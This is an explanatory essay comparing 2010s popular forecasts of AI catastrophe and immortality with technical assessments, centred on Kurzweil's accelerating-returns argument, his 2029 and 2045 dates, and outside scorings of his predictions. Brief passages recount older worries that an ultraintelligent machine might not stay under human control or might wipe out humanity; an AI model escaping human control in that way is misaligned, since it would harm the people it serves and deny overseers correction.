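# Forecasts of AI Catastrophe and Immortality in the 2010s, and How They Compared with Technical Assessments

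## Why AI was back in the news and what was forecast

During the 2010s, several scientists, inventors and entrepreneurs with large public followings forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon transform human life. Some expected machines to wipe out humanity, while others expected machines, together with advances in medicine, to end ageing and death. Both groups often predicted that this would happen within the lifetimes of people already born. Many AI researchers, biologists and philosophers replied that the forecasts rested on misunderstandings of how AI or living bodies work.

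Popular forecasts and technical assessments mostly had different audiences. A popular forecast is a prediction by anyone for the general public, in a book, talk, film or newspaper. A technical assessment is a judgement by people who research AI or biology, based on how these work. The same person can produce both. By December 2026, enough time has passed to ask where the forecasts and assessments differed, on what grounds, and which have been more accurate so far. The comparison includes sceptics, whose confident claims that something will never happen can also be wrong.

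### The revival of neural networks

Public hopes for AI had risen and collapsed before. An article in Spektrum places a series of "AI winters", periods of disappointment, between the 1970s and the mid-2000s. An old technique, the neural network, ended them. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with connections whose strengths are numbers. Nobody writes the rules of the task into it. During training, the program compares its answers with the right ones over many examples and adjusts the connection strengths a little each time to reduce the error. In the late 2000s, most specialists in computer vision thought little of this approach and assumed that a program able to recognise objects would have to be carefully designed by hand.

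*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. Graphics processors, which were built for video games and do many simple calculations at once, made training on this scale practical, and two of them finished the job in under a week. The team entered a version of the network in that year's ImageNet contest, which gave each program five guesses at the content of each picture. All five guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

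Similar gains followed in speech and language. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) attributed them largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected the best humans to keep winning for another decade or so. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from games against versions of itself.

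These results renewed interest in old forecasts. Forecasters had long relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and sceptics had long replied that speed alone would not produce intelligence. Now extra computing power was visibly improving performance, and the ImageNet team expected further gains from faster processors and larger data sets. AlphaGo also gave the impression of a machine surpassing its human teachers by practising alone, although practice improved only its play at Go and not the learning procedure its engineers had written. By the time of the match, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had publicly warned that AI might end the human race, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045 had been in print for a decade.

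### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini require only that it match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and they say they have no very precise definition in mind. Older authors often call the same thing simply "AI". The loose definition matters for forecasts because two people who agree about what machines can do can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived by the predicted year.

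Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. One way to reach it is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each AI designs a better one.

"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In general use it means the point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee; for Kurzweil it means the merger he forecast for 2045. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of it. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that the careful versions share three ingredients: acceleration, a break in human history, and superintelligence. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, whose interior no outside observer can see. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/(1 − *t*) does when *t* reaches 1. Walsh pointed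 out that many proponents claim only exponential growth, like that of 2<sup>*t*</sup>, which doubles at every step but stays finite for every *t*. An exponential curve therefore gives no date for the singularity unless someone chooses a threshold.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond the longest lifespans on record. Someone can want or forecast it on biological grounds alone, without any view about superintelligence.

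### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Histories of the singularity usually begin with the mathematician John von Neumann, on the thin evidence of one sentence in a memorial article by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The sentence contains no date and no mention of intelligent machines. It is also Ulam's wording of a talk between two people, though Eden's account presents it as something von Neumann "forecasted". On the next page, Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came out amazingly well, but that after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost at once. Ulam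 suspected that von Neumann had too much faith in the rationality of historical events.

The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

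Nothing in the argument supports that condition. The definition covers only the machine's abilities, which don't imply that it will cooperate. The condition also seems slightly circular, since a machine that volunteers instructions for its own control must already be cooperative. Later writers have not always kept the clause. For example, Walsh quoted the passage in 2016 but stopped just before it.

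Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would help or harm humanity. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages on, Good estimates the machine's value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggests a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but adds that "the sign is uncertain" because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. The worry predates the paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines at some stage "to take control", and lists a 1959 lecture in which Good described the intelligence explosion and left open whether it would lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

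Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He was more accurate about its design. Writing in the early 1960s, he guessed that the machine would probably use a very large artificial neural net, would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and would need great facility with ordinary language. His guesses fit the AI of the 2020s fairly well, except for his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio.

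Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author and computer scientist at San Diego State University, gave the idea its popular name, "the singularity", and a new date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He predicted that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but shied away from its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

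Vinge named several routes besides AI, among them computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge based the date largely on the trend in hardware and admitted that this basis was shaky. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion and the Singularity might never come. A friend had also remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a forecast whose date moved later each year, Vinge gave specific dates and said it would be surprising if the event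 came before 2005 or after 2030.

The thirty years ended in 2023, and the human era had not ended by then. It is harder to say whether the opening sentence was wrong, because it is only about the *means* of creating superhuman intelligence, and people can argue for a long time about whether those means exist. The forecast window is a better test, and it stays open for four more years.

### One premise, opposite outcomes

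Vinge's essay contains both the fearful forecast and the hopeful one. He wrote that humanity could become physically extinct if things go badly, and that this might not be the most frightening possibility. In the best case, people would become their own successors and immortality would be within reach. But Vinge doubted that a mind that never grew could enjoy immortality, and thought it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

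Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters of the 2010s supposed that machine intelligence would soon pass ours and then keep rising. Walsh noticed that both camps appeal to the singularity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, was formerly called the Singularity Institute. In its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion and treat the singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil as another name for it. Kurzweil looks forward to roughly what they want to guard against. The camps disagree about whether the resulting superintelligence will be docile, which was Good's condition, or will be us. Eden found that the frightening scenarios tend to feature separate artificial minds, while the happy ones tend to feature people who have merged their minds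 with technology.

Fisher and Severini conclude that we need to ask whether AGI will transform society at all before asking whether the transformation will be good or bad, and that public debate tends to skip to the second, more exciting question. Evidence against rapid, continuing progress in AI would therefore weaken predictions of doom and most predictions of immortality, though not those that rely on medicine alone. If the evidence instead pointed to such progress, it would support both kinds of prediction without showing which was more likely.

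Many technical critics in the 2010s rejected only part of the premise. They doubted how quickly AI would advance, or the course it would take, but did not dispute that it would eventually exceed human intelligence. Walsh, for example, argued against a runaway intelligence explosion, but predicted in the same article that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

### Dates, conditionals and impossibility claims

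Arguments about these forecasts often go wrong because people test one kind of claim as if it were another. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sorts predictions into dated milestones, scenarios, plans, and a mixed group that includes claims of impossibility. Scenarios and plans are both conditional, so for most purposes predictions can be grouped into dates, conditionals and impossibility claims.

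Forecasts that give a date are the easiest to check, as long as the forecaster said what would count. Turing did this when he estimated that by 2000 machines would have a 30% pass rate in a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation. The historian Henry Adams did not. Fisher and Severini report that he extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That year has passed, and we don't know what Adams would have accepted as a miss. Even a clear miss refutes less than people suppose. Good's "more probable than not" allowed for failure, so judging forecasts of that sort fairly requires a series of them, and the argument for an intelligence explosion could be sound even if the century was wrong. The forecaster's credentials don't help much either. When Armstrong and colleagues compared predicted dates for the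 arrival of AI, they saw no convergence and no visible difference between experts and everyone else.

A conditional forecast is a claim that if X happens, Y will follow. One example Armstrong and colleagues give, from the economist Robin Hanson, is that human-level AI which is cheap to run and easy to copy would put ordinary people out of work on a huge scale. Good's intelligence explosion is also a conditional forecast. The passage of time can't refute such a claim until X happens. This protects forecasters from being proved wrong, and it tempts critics to cite the absence of Y when nobody has yet built X. Until then, one can only examine the reasoning by identifying its assumptions, asking whether each is likely, and looking for weaker versions of X that already exist.

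A single counterexample can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but years without one cannot prove it. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an airliner that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." With AI, it is usually hard to tell what such a claim rules out. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, a result that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel. Armstrong and colleagues note that this does not limit what a machine might do, and they could derive only a weaker prediction from it, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. They treat a later argument by Bruce Edmonds the same way. Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, but this does not rule out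 superintelligence, because a program could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

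## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the dates 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045, becoming enormously more intelligent. He gave the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil, an inventor, began studying technological trends to time his products. He bases both dates on a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns.

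### Feedback and S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that two feedback loops speed up technological progress. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement makes the next one easier. And as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it. Kurzweil concluded that technology progresses exponentially, and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

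Kurzweil accepts that no single technique improves forever. A technique typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, tracing an S-shaped curve. He argues that a successor then takes over and continues the growth. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before. The envelope, a smooth line over the whole cascade, is exponential.

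Computing is Kurzweil's clearest case of accelerating returns. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

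Kurzweil accompanies the chart with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *aW*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds the growth of knowledge, the exponent itself grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

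The model's result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If good ideas get harder to find, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, growth is only quadratic and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the rate is proportional to the square of computing power, the model reaches infinity on a definite date, like Walsh's 1/(1 − *t*). Kurzweil thinks his assumptions are cautious because independent innovations multiply each other's effects, but the case for choosing exactly the exponential version is that it fits the charts.

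The physicist Theodore Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, objects that every real exponential is the early part of some S-curve, which would include the envelope. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but he puts it a couple of centuries away. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is. Past data can't settle this, because in the simplest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity at 1% of its limit grows only 1% more slowly than a true exponential would.

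A pure exponential curve has no "knee" where growth turns explosive. It grows by the same proportion in every equal interval, and changing the scale of the axes moves the apparent bend. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the knee of the curve, and in 2024 that it had entered the steep part in the early 2020s.

### What computing has done since

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the doubling time was about sixteen months. The two figures agree, since 11,200 is a little over thirteen doublings and his data run to 2023. Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview, has the ends of the chart: 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest point. That is an average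 doubling time of about eighteen months. (Kurzweil called it a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but his figures work out at about 19 quadrillion. The difference changes the doubling time by less than a month.)

This is a remarkable record for a simple extrapolation, but the growth was slower than Kurzweil had expected. Annual doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, over twenty times what he reports, and a shrinking doubling time would have produced even more. In the interview he described the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means ordinary exponential growth rather than the double exponential growth he described in 2001.

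Kurzweil's expectation that new computing techniques will succeed old ones also remains untested for this period. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. In the 2024 book, he still describes the transistor's successor as a future development. Eighteen more years of growth therefore show that chips could keep improving for longer than he thought, but not whether a replacement will arrive on time.

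Spending on AI grew faster than computing got cheaper. The computation used to train the largest models grew roughly four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, whereas computation per dollar grows only 1.7-fold a year if it doubles every sixteen months. Companies made up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts money, describes this well. But spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, so a forecaster can't extend the training trend to 2045 as Kurzweil extends the price trend.

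### From the brain to 2029

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn a price trend into a date for human-level AI. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023.

The estimate treats each connection as a simple calculator and ignores any computing inside the neuron. Kurzweil acknowledged that other estimates were much higher or lower, but argued that even large errors would move the date by only a few years. He is right as long as the doubling continues, but an estimate a thousand times too low would still require ten more doublings, which would take about thirteen years at the sixteen-month rate and move the date from 2029 to 2042.

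In 2023, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second (135 billion per dollar), roughly 1/150 of what Kurzweil had forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, because his forecast assumed a kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, that he considered at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. Adjusted for that difference, his forecast was nearly correct.

His later explanation of 2029 is harder to follow. He told Science Friday that he had assumed human abilities would require "about a trillion calculations per second," which is one 20,000th of the 2001 estimate. If he meant a trillion in total, about seven dollars' worth of computing was already enough by 2023. If he meant a trillion for one dollar, his trend reaches that around 2027, but the choice of one dollar as the threshold needs a justification.

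Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers would do so by 2020. He expected researchers to have working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

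Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design. Scientists would scan brains in ever finer detail, at first in thin frozen slices and later from inside with tiny robots, and build models of each region. He reasoned that scanning resolution was doubling every year and that models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs the argument, points out that he argues software will improve quickly but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. The software entrepreneur Paul Allen also disputed this part of the argument.

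AI advanced instead through neural networks, which owed little to brain scans. Kurzweil had allowed for this in 2001, when he also described training huge neural networks and letting them read the world's literature. In his 2024 book, he attributes their success to cheap computing, whose price-performance rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. His belief that better hardware would make the software possible has therefore held up much better than his account of where the software would come from.

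### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a comparison between the computing power of machines and that of all humanity. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he estimated that all human brains together perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. The world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of the human race. He considered this change deep enough to call the Singularity.

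This result depends heavily on the doubling time. The 480 months from 2005 to 2045 allow thirty doublings if each takes sixteen months, but only twenty if each takes twenty-four.

| Doubling time | Doublings, 2005–2045 | Growth by 2045 | Year of a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 | about a trillionfold | 2035 |
| 16 months | 30 | about a billionfold | 2045 |
| 18 months | 27 | about a hundred-millionfold | 2050 |
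| 24 months | 20 | about a millionfold | 2065 |

Over forty years, a quantity that doubles every sixteen months grows about a thousand times as much as one that doubles every twenty-four, though a forecaster could easily regard the two rates as much the same.

The factor of a billion in the sixteen-month row doesn't support the 2045 calculation, which started from a different point. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10<sup>26</sup> by the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or one every five months. He did expect growth to speed up this much. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he forecasts a millionfold gain in 20 years and a billionfold gain in 25, which requires ten doublings in the last five years. At the steady sixteen-month doubling time he reported in 2024, the same thirty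 doublings would take forty years and end in the early 2070s. The book nevertheless says that events have "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

The threshold is also arbitrary. By the same calculation, each year's new machines would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts asks why that point would be less disruptive than what follows. Also, a billion times the computing power does not necessarily mean a billion times the intelligence.

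Merging with machines would require a further technology. Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries during the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to remote computers. In 2001 he supported this by citing a miniaturisation trend in which devices shrank about 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade. Extending that trend gives a date when robots could be small enough. They would also have to steer, draw power and exchange signals with neurons without damaging them, and the price of computing has no bearing on when engineers will achieve that.

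### The milestone charts

Kurzweil sees computing as the latest part of an acceleration that began with life. His 2005 book plots milestones from the first living things to the personal computer, with how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

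Choosing the right milestones is enough to produce such a line. Take one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, and on Kurzweil's axes they make a perfectly straight line. This works for any history with something to list in each period. People also tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. Kurzweil's chart, for example, has separate entries for the computer and the personal computer, but a single entry for all reptiles. Someone who divided history this way in the 19th century would have found it accelerating towards their own time.

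Kurzweil answers that the line doesn't depend on his choices. He combined fifteen lists of key events, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with some scatter. This shows that he did not rig the chart, but it does not rule out the objection. Combining lists averages out the compilers' independent errors but does not remove a bias they share, and they all looked back from about the same moment, with the same detailed knowledge of recent times.

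The lists also overlap. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, who combined twelve outside sources with a list of his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Kurzweil presents the resulting 28 "canonical milestones" as further confirmation of the trend, although they come largely from the same material.

A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without reference to Kurzweil is better evidence. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits the list closely with a curve that becomes infinite around 2027, and notes that a 1960 equation for world population has nearly the same form. That similarity offers limited support, because population growth has slowed since the 1960s and no longer follows the equation. Panov's list is also limited because he, like Kurzweil, compiled it looking back from the present.

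Modis read the same data as an S-curve whose fastest change came around 1990. Two decades after his original article, he returned to the question in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* to look for new milestones, which make a fairer test than old ones. An exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. The result is evidence against Kurzweil only as far as one trusts Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted the neural networks of the 2010s would score the test differently.

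Computing mostly avoids this problem, because speed and price are measurable and nobody has to decide which machines were historically important. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculator from 1901 could compete with a computer from 2001. The selection problem returns when Kurzweil extends the law to technology in general. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he shows the technologies that follow the law and omits the many that don't.

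There is no comparable unit for progress as a whole. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of 2000, in fourteen years, and then another twenty in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, keeps halving the interval and after fifteen cycles arrives at a few hours, which he considers absurd. But Kurzweil proposed that the rate doubles every decade. Under that rule, the third and fourth instalments take about four and a half and three and a half years, and the intervals shrink more slowly from there. Neither calculation can be checked without a way to measure a year of progress.

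### Would the law survive a different history?

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the law by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Any of these would shift the milestones far from their current dates. Anyone who thinks the law sets the pace of history must therefore reject much of what scientists believe about planets, evolution and societies. The team found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and concluded that it works best as a literary device.

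The check counts most strongly against the claim that the law caused the milestones to follow a smooth curve. They could still have done so by chance, but a chance pattern gives no reason to expect the next milestone to fit it.

The narrower claim about computing passes the test, because Armstrong and colleagues could think of few ways for technological civilisation to have lasted through the previous fifty years without exponential improvement in computers. The trend had already moved from one kind of hardware to another, so it probably did not depend on any single invention. They suspect that it does depend on a free market. They also note that nobody agrees on why the trend holds, which weakens any prediction that it will continue. Being unable to imagine a different past is modest evidence about the next fifty years, when chipmakers will be working much closer to the size of atoms.

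The evolutionary history makes the two dates seem more momentous but provides very little evidence for them. The case for the dates depends on the computing trend and on separate assumptions about software and brain implants.

### The dates in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, he said that people would have fully merged with AI by 2045 (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). In a January 2026 podcast interview, he repeated 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the Singularity.

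Kurzweil's standard for 2029 has risen. In 1999 and 2005 it was the Turing test, on which he has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than most versions use. By 2024 he was also describing AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can. In January 2026 he defined it as expert-level performance in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. No human could meet that standard, so a machine might equal any individual person in 2029 and still fall short of it. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes yet another criterion, public agreement: "we really won't be convinced in 2026."

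Kurzweil's claim for 2045 has shrunk. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he says that merging with AI will multiply human intelligence a billionfold. At MIT he said a millionfold, and in January 2026 a thousandfold. The first figure is a million times the last, a difference of about 27 years of growth at a sixteen-month doubling time. If the date came from his growth curve, a lower threshold should have brought it forward and slower growth should have pushed it back, but it has stayed at 2045.

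## How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those years have passed, and several people have checked his predictions. Their scores for the 2009 predictions differ widely. Kurzweil says at least 86% were right or nearly right, while two outside panels put the share at 43% and 30%.

### Kurzweil's own scores

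In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. He rated three others as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one as wrong, though he said he had not meant that one seriously.

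Kurzweil published the full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), that October. He now counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, a figure his admirers still quote. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, titled a newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

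Some of the 147 predictions were hard to get wrong. For example, Kurzweil gave himself separate marks for predicting renewed interest in the Turing test, serious speculation about whether computers could be conscious, and growing interest in philosophy because of intelligent machines.

### What outside assessors found

Armstrong and colleagues divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and looked for volunteers to rate them on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered and nine took part. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, rating them on a five-point scale from true to false. One person rated all 172, the others rated at least ten each, and together they gave 531 ratings.

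*Assessing Kurzweil* let assessors count a prediction as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011, two years late. Accurate predictions counted even if they were trivial. Assessors were not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt. They also had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, which ruled out statements that made sense only in hindsight.

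Of the volunteers' 531 marks, 146 were "true", 82 "weakly true", 73 "weakly false", 172 "false" and 58 undecided. That makes 43% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. (Armstrong and colleagues give the first figure as 42% because they added rounded percentages.) The volunteer who marked every statement supplied about a third of the data, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed these shares by only about one percentage point. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering site, was harsher, with 30% of marks true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. That result is less reliable because the group's members chose which statements to mark.

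Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four people gave 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every prediction. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the ratings as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (rounded).

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right |
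|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 43% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The fall from 43% to 24% probably exaggerates how much worse the 2019 predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* allowed the second panel no grace period, so a statement had to be true in 2019 itself. Assessors also had to ignore the COVID-19 pandemic, which within months briefly made most meetings and teaching remote. Excluding the pandemic seems fair, since Kurzweil had expected better technology to cause this change.

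Neither panel was a random sample of informed people. Readers of these forums follow technology closely, and many take the idea of a singularity seriously, which might make them generous, though they might also want to distance themselves from its most famous advocate. Two of the 2019 assessors, Jaime Sevilla and Daniel Kokotajlo, went on to forecast AI progress professionally. Some of Kurzweil's defenders complained that assessors mark predictions false because they haven't heard of the latest products. This may explain a few marks, but technology enthusiasts probably miss fewer new products than most people do.

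A bigger weakness is that nobody gave the same assessors another forecaster's predictions from 1999, so there is nothing to compare 43% with. Armstrong and colleagues considered that figure impressive because many of the statements were specific, but they admitted that this is hard to judge in hindsight. The 172 statements also provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would, because many depend on computers getting faster and cheaper and so tend to succeed or fail together.

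### Why the scores differ so much

Late predictions explain only a little of the gap. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true a few years late, on the grounds that he predicted by decade and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. But only 12 of the 147 predictions needed this allowance. If those 12 were counted as wrong, his score would still be 78%, and the nine volunteers also allowed two extra years.

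The allowance can also cover a large error. Kurzweil had predicted that the top supercomputer in 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In late 2010 the fastest machine was nearly eight times slower, and one critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a computer of that speed, due to start operating in 2012. Both views are fair, because if speed doubles every year, a prediction that is three years early is also eight times too high.

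Most of the gap comes from how the scorers read the predictions. When a prediction doesn't say how common something will be, Kurzweil counts it as correct if the thing exists at all. He marked "Lifetime patient records are maintained in computer databases" correct, although the survey he cites found that only 38% of American office-based doctors used even a partial electronic system. His reading is defensible, but few readers in 1999 would have taken the sentence to mean that only some doctors would keep records this way.

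Kurzweil was just as flexible when a prediction did say how common something would be. He marked his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" correct because people carry phones and music players in their pockets, and he also cited a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and expected multi-core processors to make up the rest, with each core counting as a computer.

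Kurzweil's main complaint about his critics was selection bias. He wrote that one of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. This is a good objection to a magazine article, but it doesn't apply to the volunteers, who worked from the whole list in random order.

Kurzweil's score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Many of the predictions have several parts, and such a prediction is false if any part is false. If each of four parts has an 80% chance of coming true, and they are independent, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Before recruiting the volunteers, Armstrong had scored ten predictions by himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who rescored them, requiring every part to be right, gave Kurzweil between 10% and 20%.

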